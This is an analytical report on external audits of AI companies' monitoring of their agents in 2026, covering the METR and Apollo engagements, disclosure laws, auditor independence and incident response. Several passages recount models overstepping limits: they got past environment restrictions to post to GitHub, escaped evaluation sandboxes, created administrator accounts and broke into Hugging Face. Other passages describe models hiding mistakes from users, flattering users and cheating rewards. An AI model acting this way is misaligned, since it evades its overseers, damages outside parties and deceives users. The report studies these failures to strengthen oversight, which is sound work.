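METR wrote a private report for each company, which could then redact or anonymise any unpublished information about itself for the public report. METR noted these changes only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. The companies saw a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve it. OpenAI kept more control over METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol that June. METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post.

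The weakest rule in the four-company exercise was the "silent exit", which let a company withdraw for any reason, without public notice, until it had approved its unpublished information for the report. All four stayed, so the rule did no harm this time. But if a company were missing from a future report, readers wouldn't know whether it had declined to take part or had left after seeing unfavourable results. METR could fix this by naming the participants on the first day.

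METR acknowledges that it needs good relationships with the companies and that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. Omitting weak claims is ordinary caution, but METR also tried to avoid inviting comparisons between the companies. That is a greater loss, because a customer or regulator might reasonably want to know which of the four monitors its agents best.

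### Three weeks inside OpenAI

From 21 July to 11 August 2026, the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents. The two researchers had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI staff accompanied them on site, where they worked on company devices that never left the building.

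METR found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring and estimated that only about 75% to 94% of the relevant agent traffic was eligible for it, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*. OpenAI had said that monitoring covered about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic. The two figures may describe different sets of traffic, but readers can't tell how much of the difference this explains, so METR and OpenAI should both publish exactly what they counted.

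OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary. The company could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the researchers could not independently disclose that it had done so. This was a step back from METR's May review of Anthropic. Readers who don't know about a redaction can't allow for it, so they place too much confidence in what remains.

OpenAI told the two organisations that it had since patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs. They assessed the monitoring as it stood on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was expanding it while they worked. The pilot is therefore good evidence about the summer's monitoring but only weak evidence about the current system. OpenAI and METR have provisionally agreed on a broader assessment of the monitors, and retesting the repairs would be the obvious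 first step.

Apollo Research's next engagement at OpenAI will involve six people for four months. That is about 16 times as large as the pilot, which would have taken 32 working days if two researchers worked every weekday. The engagement is one of four agreements that OpenAI signed on 16 November with assessors who will work partly inside the company. Apollo will examine whether training encouraged models to work covertly against their developers and whether the safeguards would detect it. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that the company's own monitors missed.

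Apollo's publication terms are better than those of the summer pilot. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how each redaction affects its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

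thezvi welcomes these agreements but argues that they fall well short of what Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September, which was evaluators with the same access as employees. The assessors have no access to the company's internal chat, and OpenAI limits whom they may talk to. His most important objection is that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. The assessors will read arguments and run tests, some of them with excellent access, but they won't carry out the kind of inspection that could show, for example, why a training run continued for two hours after the company's own rule should have stopped it.

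### What laws and pledges let outsiders check

Legal duties could fill that gap, because a company has less freedom to set the terms of an inspection required by law than those of a voluntary one. The table covers the main rules that apply to safeguards in use.

| Law or pledge | Main duties | What an outsider can verify |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers | Whether the company's visible conduct matches its framework |
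| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours | The same, with earlier notice of incidents for the state |
| Illinois's SB 315, with audits from 1 January 2028 | Commission a yearly independent compliance audit and publish a summary | An auditor's opinion on whether the company complied |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Report to the EU's AI Office on risks and safeguards, and keep monitoring models after release | Much more for the regulator than for the public |
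| White House accord of September 2026 | Set up internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee | Whether the company has hired an auditor, and more if it chooses to publish |

California's SB 53 and the RAISE Act rely mainly on disclosure. The disclosures help researchers compare a company's promises with its behaviour, but neither law gives them access to the company's logs. SB 53 requires a company to describe in its framework how it uses outside assessors, but doesn't require it to use any. Incident reports are also a poor way to learn about missing safeguards. SB 53's definition of a critical incident mainly covers actual harm and models that deceive their developers, so a classifier that was off for eleven months with no known harm would probably not qualify. Whistleblowers may be more useful in such a case, since an engineer who finds a missing classifier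 can report it before anyone exploits the gap.

Illinois goes furthest towards inspection. SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to commission audits and publish summaries of them (MINT Research, *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, 2026). Auditors, like prosecutors, will find it hard to show that a company has broken a vague promise, so a company could make its audits easier to pass by loosening its framework, unless the state or the auditors insist on measurable commitments.

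The EU code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Signatories send the AI Office reports on their most capable models and, with some exceptions, agree to have independent outsiders evaluate them. Since August, the European Commission has also had the power to demand documents and run its own evaluations, which matters more for checking safeguards in use. A regulator that suspected a gap could ask for a month of traffic counts and classifier verdicts for every route, though the public would have to trust it to do so.

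The code also covers more kinds of risk than the two American disclosure laws. In Brundage and colleagues' comparison, it fully covers deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, and information security. SB 53 and the RAISE Act fully cover only information security and partly cover the other two. The code also partly covers emotional dependence on AI and similar social harms, which neither law covers. An auditor who checked only legal compliance in California or New York could therefore ignore some safeguards entirely, including a filter meant to protect users in a mental health crisis.

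On 29 September, President Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's term for AI). The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. They agreed to four layers of control. Each company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and unintended access to other systems. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and then an outside auditor or evaluator checks it too. An independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

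As written, the accord is the most complete of the five arrangements, and it directly addresses whether safeguards work in operation. But it has no legal force. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that Trump called it morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method. Each company can choose a friendly auditor and give it a narrow question. OpenAI already presents its November agreements as meeting its commitments under the accord, even though none of the four assessors will check whether the company follows its own procedures.

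The companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December, with January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). Reuters gives 31 January 2027 as the deadline for the minimum standards. So the companies will choose their auditors, and perhaps agree on the scope of the work, up to a month before there is a common standard to audit against. They could avoid committing to a weak audit by signing short contracts in December and setting the full scope once the standards exist.

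### Independence, secrecy and a shortage of assessors

METR is funded by donations and doesn't accept payment for its assessments. METR's *Updates* records about $71 million in new commitments over the six months to August 2026. This protects it from the most obvious conflict of interest, but it still depends on the companies for access to their models, and a company that disliked its conclusions could choose not to invite it back. The companies also give METR free tokens for using their models. Its investigation of the Hugging Face incident, which covered roughly one week of agents' activity, used about $400,000 worth of tokens at OpenAI's expense.

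So far this dependence has limited what METR publishes but has not stopped it from being critical. METR told Anthropic in May that its argument was inadequate and in November that its public report understated the pace of progress, and Anthropic kept working with METR in between. This record is encouraging, but both companies were under public pressure to look open, and neither has yet had to decide whether to let METR publish a finding that could stop a major launch.

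Paid auditors may expect a favourable report to bring them more work, even if their fee doesn't depend on the result. Under common guidelines in other industries, an auditor's independence is doubtful if one client provides more than 10% or 15% of its fees. An auditor that worked only for the accord's six signatories would exceed both limits even if it audited all six and earned the same amount from each, because each would provide about 17% of its fees. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the threshold may have to be higher for AI, or that auditors could take on other kinds of client. They also want research on ways to pay auditors that don't depend on the audited company, and a body to supervise the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees the auditors of American public companies. Such a body would be especially useful under the Illinois law, which lets developers choose their auditors.

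The companies have good reasons to be careful about whom they let in. The Straits Times reports that they worry evaluators could carry proprietary information to rivals. Attackers also target assessors, and an assessor with secrets from four leading companies would be attractive to steal from. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key giving access to public models and later probed its systems for weaknesses. It believes they obtained no sensitive information.

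Developers can address most of these worries by providing secure working conditions rather than by reducing access. In the summer pilot, OpenAI used supervised visits and company devices, and the researchers still found real weaknesses. Software can also protect both sides. In a pilot that MINT Research describes, Google could not see the evaluator's test prompts, which prevents a developer from training its model to pass. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried a similar arrangement, though only on small systems not in commercial use.

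Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, gives a stronger reason for redacting the published results. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepts that Anthropic's many redactions make METR's work harder to check. But he argues that explaining what was speeding up the company's research would give competitors a roadmap and increase the risk METR was worried about. That argument is persuasive for research methods, but much less so for basic facts about safeguards, such as the share of traffic that a monitor covers or the number of days a classifier was off. Once a company has closed the gap, it can publish those facts without helping a competitor build anything. Assessors should at least be free to say that a redaction exists and whether it affects their conclusions, as Apollo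 now can.

The shortage of qualified people may be harder to solve than secrecy. The Frontier Model Forum wrote in 2025 that few organisations could do rigorous and secure assessments, and that few experts combined testing skill with deep knowledge of a field such as biology. Many of the people who know these systems best also own shares in the companies that build them. Brundage and colleagues would bar people from leading an audit of a company they own shares in, but let them help with narrow technical tasks if they disclose their holdings. This seems a fair compromise while the profession is so small.

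Six companies now have to find auditors in the same few weeks, and a few organisations will probably do much of the work. METR has already worked with four of the six, so if its methods miss a type of problem, that problem could go undetected at several companies. A company could help the few available assessors get more done by preparing the routine evidence in advance, including its list of routes, its exemptions, and a year of traffic counts and trigger tests. The assessors could then check a few of these records against the servers and spend the rest of their visit looking for anything the company forgot to list.

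## How gaps have been found and what to do after finding one

Outside assessors have found some gaps in safeguards, as METR and Redwood Research did in OpenAI's monitoring in summer 2026. Other documented gaps were discovered when staff used a new model, a victim went public, or a reporter tried a feature again after the company had announced a fix.

| Case | What people believed | What was true | How long it lasted | Who noticed |
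|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's long-running model, 2026 | Existing tests covered its likely failures | It kept looking for ways around limits that had stopped earlier models | Not published | OpenAI, during limited internal use |
| Hugging Face breach, 2026 | Models under test could not reach the internet | They could, and no behaviour monitor was running | 55 days, with a short break | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
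| Anthropic's outside evaluations, 2026 | The test environment had no internet access | A wrong setting had left it open | Not clear | Anthropic, after OpenAI's disclosure |
| API key at Anthropic, 2026 | Contractors used models only for assigned work | A few had a key that let them do more | Several weeks | An outsider |
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | The update was ready for release | It flattered users and agreed too readily | About four days | Users |
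| ChatGPT in long conversations, 2025 | ChatGPT steered people in crisis towards help | This could weaken as a conversation went on | Unknown | A family that sued |
| Grok's image limits, 2026 | Grok no longer made sexualised pictures of real people | It often still did | At least two weeks after the announced fix | Journalists |

### Gaps that companies found themselves

In spring 2026 OpenAI gave its staff limited access to a model designed to work alone for very long periods. The same model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. During one internal evaluation, staff told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's chat system, but the task instructions were to publish them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. OpenAI reports that the model spent an hour getting past the restrictions on its environment and then published the results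 on GitHub. Earlier models had given up when they hit those restrictions.

OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub submission, but other people had already seen it and used the method in their own record-setting entries. The company later paused access to the model, which could prevent further incidents but couldn't undo what the model had already published.

Limited use worked here because someone was watching the sessions and OpenAI could withdraw the model without upsetting customers. Limited use is still a weak way to find rare failures, because a small group of staff gives the model far fewer tasks than customers would.

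The Hugging Face breach took much longer to recognise. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company's misbehaviour monitors weren't running on the evaluations where the breach began, but staff had three warnings before the models reached Hugging Face's systems.

- In late May, an internal team saw a model exchanging messages with others and reaching the internet, neither of which it was allowed to do.
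- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to an evaluation, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it.
- On 4 July, the models' activity knocked out an internal server. Responders found that someone or something had gained administrator access to it, so they replaced it, and evaluations resumed on 7 July.

By 8 July the models were back on the internet, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI's staff did not find evidence that their own models were involved until 20 July, after another security alert.

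The staff on call did not stop the evaluation on 27 June, two weeks before the breach. They may have taken the alert as a sign that the test was working, because a model taking a hacking test is expected to behave like a hacker. This is another reason to rate alerts by the boundary a model crosses, even if its behaviour would be normal inside that boundary.

The leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant the messages between models were, although another team had seen some of them in May. A monitor would have helped, as would a shared log where both teams recorded what they had seen.

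OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to investigate its own evaluations. Nine days later, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. An outside partner ran the test environment, and a wrong setting had left its internet connection open. The models had been told that they had no internet access and that the exercise was simulated, so they may have explained away evidence that the systems were real.

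Anthropic had monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. It might have found the incidents much later, or never, if OpenAI had kept quiet. This is one of the best arguments for prompt disclosure, because a company that describes its own failure gives competitors something specific to look for.

### Gaps that outsiders found

In April 2026, someone outside Anthropic told the company that contractors were misusing its models. A few people at data-labelling vendors had used a flaw to obtain an API key, then used it to access models for purposes other than their assigned work. The Next Web reports that the models included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable, which was available this way for about two weeks without classifiers to block dangerous biology. Nobody took the models themselves or reached customer data.

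Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of hearing about it and closed the access path the same day, but the path had already been open for several weeks. If "several" means three, the 90 minutes were about 0.3% of the time it was open. Anthropic could have shortened that time far more by noticing the problem sooner than by responding faster, for example with an alert when an account that normally rates answers starts using a different model.

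Users were the first to expose the problem with an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it on 28 April, after users complained that it praised almost anything they wrote. OpenAI said the following month that its standard tests had looked good and that people in a small trial had seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), so it had no measurement to weigh against the good results, and it released the update.

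The testers were right, and their unease deserved more weight than the scores because none of the scores measured what bothered them. A company can require someone to investigate a tester's vague complaint before launch, even if every test has passed.

Companies can also search for users' complaints automatically. Sheahan describes a method in which a reasoning model reads users' responses in real conversations to work out when the chatbot has done something wrong and what it was. This could find failures that nobody thought to test for. It would probably work less well for sycophancy than for most other faults, because many people like being flattered.

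A more serious weakness drew attention in August 2025, when the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI. They alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged him and that the company's systems had flagged hundreds of his messages without ending the conversations. OpenAI denies responsibility for his death. On the day of the lawsuit, it acknowledged that its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training could degrade in long ones. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a crisis line when someone first mentioned suicide, but many messages later give an answer that broke its rules.

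A company can easily test whether its safeguards weaken in long conversations by putting the same message at the start of a conversation, after 50 exchanges and after 200, and comparing the answers. Courts can also uncover such weaknesses because they can order a company to hand over records that journalists and customers could not obtain. But a lawsuit usually begins after someone has been hurt, and the evidence may take years to become public.

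In January 2026, the social network X announced new restrictions on Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, after an outcry over sexualised pictures of real people made with it. Reuters reporters then asked Grok to make such pictures from photographs of themselves and their colleagues, and found that the restrictions had not worked. Grok complied with most of their requests, even when they wrote that the person in the picture had not agreed. Any competent tester at the company could have run the same check before the announcement.

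### Why the public cases are a biased sample

The seven cases can't show how people usually find gaps, because the public hears only about gaps that somebody found and chose to reveal. Knowing the usual methods would help companies spend their money on the ones that work best.

Mother Jones cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which their models got past monitors or other safeguards, mostly in internal safety testing. Axios's sources said most of the results were not public and had caused no known harm.

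Companies have also kept quiet about incidents they knew of. In September 2026, outside researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported about 17,000 posts by AI agents on a German wiki for software developers, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. OpenAI officials already knew that the company's agents were responsible and had decided not to disclose it, according to a Reuters report in The Business Times, *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*. OpenAI later said that the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already described. Anyone who classified the case from public reports alone would wrongly credit the outside researchers with finding it first.

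Published cases can give a badly distorted picture of who finds gaps. Suppose companies find 900 gaps themselves and publish one in 100 of them, while outsiders find another 100 and publish half. Readers would see nine cases from companies and 50 from outsiders, and would conclude that outsiders find 85% of gaps, when the true figure is 10%. Both counts would also leave out gaps that nobody has found.

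The public cases better support narrower conclusions. A single case is enough to disprove a company's claim that it would certainly notice a particular kind of failure. The cases also show that each of these routes can uncover gaps, so a company that ignores tips or complaints gives up a proven source of information.

A count of faults is much more informative when someone checks everything in a defined group. In April 2026 Anthropic stopped all changes to its reinforcement learning environments (the practice tasks on which it trains models) for about a month while staff reviewed them. The company flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for faults such as broken tasks, wrong settings or rewards that a model could earn by cheating. Public incidents can't be turned into a percentage like this, because the total number of cases they come from is unknown. The 10% figure still depends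 on the reviewers' judgment, and Anthropic found that people had sometimes wrongly dismissed its automated monitors' warnings as false alarms.

### Containing the problem

Whoever finds a gap has to first stop it from doing more damage. If a classifier is off, staff can switch it on, or close the unprotected route until they can. If a model is misbehaving, they can stop the job. They should copy the logs and affected files before repairing anything, because the repair may destroy evidence.

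On 5 July 2026, in the first of OpenAI's two attempts that month to fix the problem, staff took the compromised server offline, kept a copy of its storage, blocked the weaknesses they knew about and started a replacement. This repaired the server but left the models free to look for another way out, and they found one within two days of the restart.

On 20 July OpenAI blocked the evaluation and initially cut off all outside network access from its research environment. It also removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created. By 23 July staff reported that they had shut down all work with that family of models, but on 29 July they found one more version still in light use. A company with a current list of everywhere each model runs could find a leftover version like this in an hour.

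Saved files also helped OpenAI identify the victim. Responders found Hugging Face credentials among files preserved from an online account the models had used. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials after its own intrusion, so the two companies realised they were probably investigating the same event. If OpenAI's staff had deleted everything, they might have taken much longer to make the connection.

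A restart needs a written explanation of the cause as well as independent approval. On 7 July, requiring that explanation might have prompted someone to ask why the models had sought administrator access. OpenAI is adding rules to its incident plan on who can pause work, isolate systems, notify victims and approve a restart.

### Searching past records and other systems

Once the immediate danger is over, staff need to find out what happened while the safeguard wasn't working. They should search back to the last date with evidence that it worked, which may be long before the first known incident. Suppose a trigger test passed on 1 March, the first suspicious conversation dates from 15 March, and an engineer noticed the fault on 20 March. Staff should search all 19 days, because conversations before the 15th may have been harmful without looking suspicious.

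Anthropic investigated the gap on its contractor platforms by running a model over eleven months of transcripts. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI went further back, examining millions of records from earlier training and evaluations, and used what it learned to make its monitors better at recognising that kind of behaviour. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that cheating and forbidden communication between models had increased during a training run that contributed to the model mainly responsible for the breach. A monitor tuned to a known incident will mostly find similar incidents, so staff should also read a random sample of the unflagged records.

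The same fault may exist in systems where nobody has complained yet. OpenAI missed an opportunity to check for this. After pausing its long-running model, the company built a monitor that follows an entire task, because a series of acceptable steps can lead to a result that nobody would approve. By 20 July the monitor had covered staff use of the model for several weeks. OpenAI published its account of the monitor's success the same day it linked its models to the Hugging Face breach, which had begun in evaluations without such monitoring. Evaluations would have been an obvious place to look in June for other persistent models running unmonitored.

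OpenAI has since closed much of this gap. It now monitors all frontier reinforcement learning runs and evaluations as well as internal use of Codex, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

After its own July incidents, Anthropic ran automated monitors over a wider set of recent internal evaluations of unreleased models, including evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity. In the evaluations that used its standard isolation tools, it found no case of a model breaking out to reach forbidden outside resources. It did find incorrect settings that models had made use of, but none had led to a compromise of outside systems. A company wants to find such faults while they are still harmless, since the next model might do more with them.

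Anthropic also asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards to check that the environment is sealed before each evaluation, watch the model in real time and confirm that the task can be solved. The last check matters because models that can't complete a task often look for another way to succeed. During the Hugging Face incident, 93% of the tasks that OpenAI's models discussed with one another came from a set of 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved.

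### Correcting earlier claims

When a gap is found in a safeguard, statements that the company published months earlier in good faith may turn out to be false. Someone should search its risk reports, system cards and letters to regulators for every sentence that relied on the safeguard. Anthropic did part of this when it raised its February risk rating after learning about the contractor platforms. It published the correction in its next risk report. Someone who reads only the February document could still be misled, so Anthropic should add a dated note there too.

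Assessors have to correct their statements too. METR had said that OpenAI fixed all the vulnerabilities from the summer pilot that affected OpenAI's production safeguards, but amended that statement on 29 October. Diario TI reports that OpenAI now says it has fixed most of them and is still working on one. The change is small, but a customer who relied on the original statement would want to know about it.

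Anthropic has tried using AI to check its claims before publication. For the August 2026 risk report, it gave Claude Mythos 5 access to internal documents, code and chat channels and asked whether the draft left out or misrepresented anything. The 24-minute review found that one section was "more reassuring than the full record supports" and that Anthropic had completely redacted an incident it could have described in general terms. Anthropic called the criticisms fair but published the report without fully addressing them, saying more work would have been worthwhile if it had had extra time.

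A company's own model is hardly an independent reviewer, a limitation noted in the review. But it can compare a draft with thousands of internal messages in less time than a person needs to read the draft, so it is a good way to find errors before an outsider does. Anthropic would get more value from the review by running it early enough to act on the results.

### Turning the failure into a test

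Staff can then add the incident to their regression tests and replays. OpenAI evaluates its monitors partly on recorded incidents, according to *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). OpenAI also found that models that improved on tests built from real failures behaved more safely in later use.

Before restoring access to its long-running model, OpenAI repeated a small number of tasks in which the model had previously misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low severity. In one missed case, the model issued a command to end every process it had permission to end on its machine, but the command timed out before it ran. In another, the model tried and failed to get into other employees' computers.

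Those ratings seem too generous, because only a timeout and a locked door prevented more damage, and a severity rating shouldn't depend on luck.

thezvi, in *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, objects to the whole approach of patching one problem after another, which he compares to sitting on a time bomb. He is right that a model could learn to avoid the particular failures in a test while keeping the tendency that caused them. As with saved jailbreaks, staff can reduce this risk by writing several versions of each incident, with different tasks and tools, and keeping some of them out of training.

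### OpenAI's disclosure framework

Until September 2026, OpenAI decided case by case whether to tell the public about misbehaviour by its models. TheWrap's *OpenAI Shares 6 'Concerning' Incidents Involving Its AI Models* quotes the company describing its earlier disclosures as "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal". The company often waited until it had several cases to report together.

Under OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on 16 September, any employee can flag a case, and the company's safety and alignment staff decide whether to investigate and publish it. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, OpenAI aims to publish within six business days if a case needs little more investigation and within 12 if it needs some technical review. Complex cases, including those that may require notifying another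 organisation, have no fixed timetable.

ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* says each report should explain what happened, what harm it did, how the company discovered it and what it will do next. The requirement to say how OpenAI discovered a case is especially valuable. If other companies also reported this for every case, researchers could eventually count how often each method finds gaps instead of guessing from the most famous cases.

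OpenAI published six reports with the framework. They describe cases such as a model that hid its mistakes from users and another that uploaded a file to the internet so that it could cite the file as a source. The oldest case dates from October 2025, eleven months before the public learned about it. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* notes that Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI also reported similar incidents months after they happened.

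The framework's main weakness is that the most serious cases can take the longest. OpenAI has said that the Hugging Face incident would have gone into the track with no deadline. Complex investigations take time, but a company can publish a short notice first and explain later, as OpenAI did with this incident. It disclosed the incident on 21 July, one day after making the connection, added an update on 29 July and linked to its full findings on 26 August (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI should make this sequence the rule for complex cases and set a deadline for the first notice.

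The company still decides which cases the public hears about. Under the framework, an employee could have flagged the wiki episode, but reviewers might have made the same decision not to publish it. OpenAI could make such decisions easier to check by reporting each quarter how many cases employees flagged, how many it disclosed and why it withheld the rest. It plans to develop more objective criteria with other developers, researchers and regulators.

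Some early signs suggest that the new policy has changed what OpenAI discloses. Mother Jones reports that later in September, the company revealed that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with several US government websites, although it didn't consider any of the actions breaches. In the spring, it had treated the lack of a security breach as a reason to say nothing about the wiki.

### Reporting deadlines

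The law also requires some incidents to be reported. The table compares the main deadlines for developers of the most capable models with OpenAI's voluntary targets.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | 15 days for a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| EU code of practice | In force for companies that signed it | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm |
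| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | 72 hours for a critical safety incident |
| OpenAI's framework | Voluntary | 6 or 12 business days, with no deadline for complex cases |

The reports required by law go to government bodies, while OpenAI's targets are for telling the public. OpenAI's slower target of twelve business days is usually 16 calendar days, which is close to California's limit.

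All the legal deadlines run from when a company learns of an incident, so a company can meet them even if it detects the incident late. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach well within all of these limits if the clock started on 20 July. A 15-day deadline counted from late May, when a team first saw the models on the internet, would have expired around 10 June, a month before the breach. A company should therefore start its internal clock when anyone first reports something odd, even if the legal one starts later.

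None of these laws sets a deadline for telling the victim, though other laws, such as those on data breaches, may. OpenAI took 30 days to inform the Australian government about its agent's access to a health services portal, ten times as long as New York will allow for reporting a critical incident to the state. Victims need to know quickly because they may need to change passwords and investigate intrusions of their own. A company can tell them within a day that something has happened, even if it doesn't yet know why.

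Like SB 53, the other three sets of rules usually won't cover a safeguard that was off but caused no known harm. OpenAI's framework, for example, covers models that don't behave as intended, but the models on Anthropic's contractor platforms may have behaved as intended. Developers should therefore publish a separate record of safeguard outages, giving the route, the dates, the amount of traffic, who noticed and what the search of past records found.
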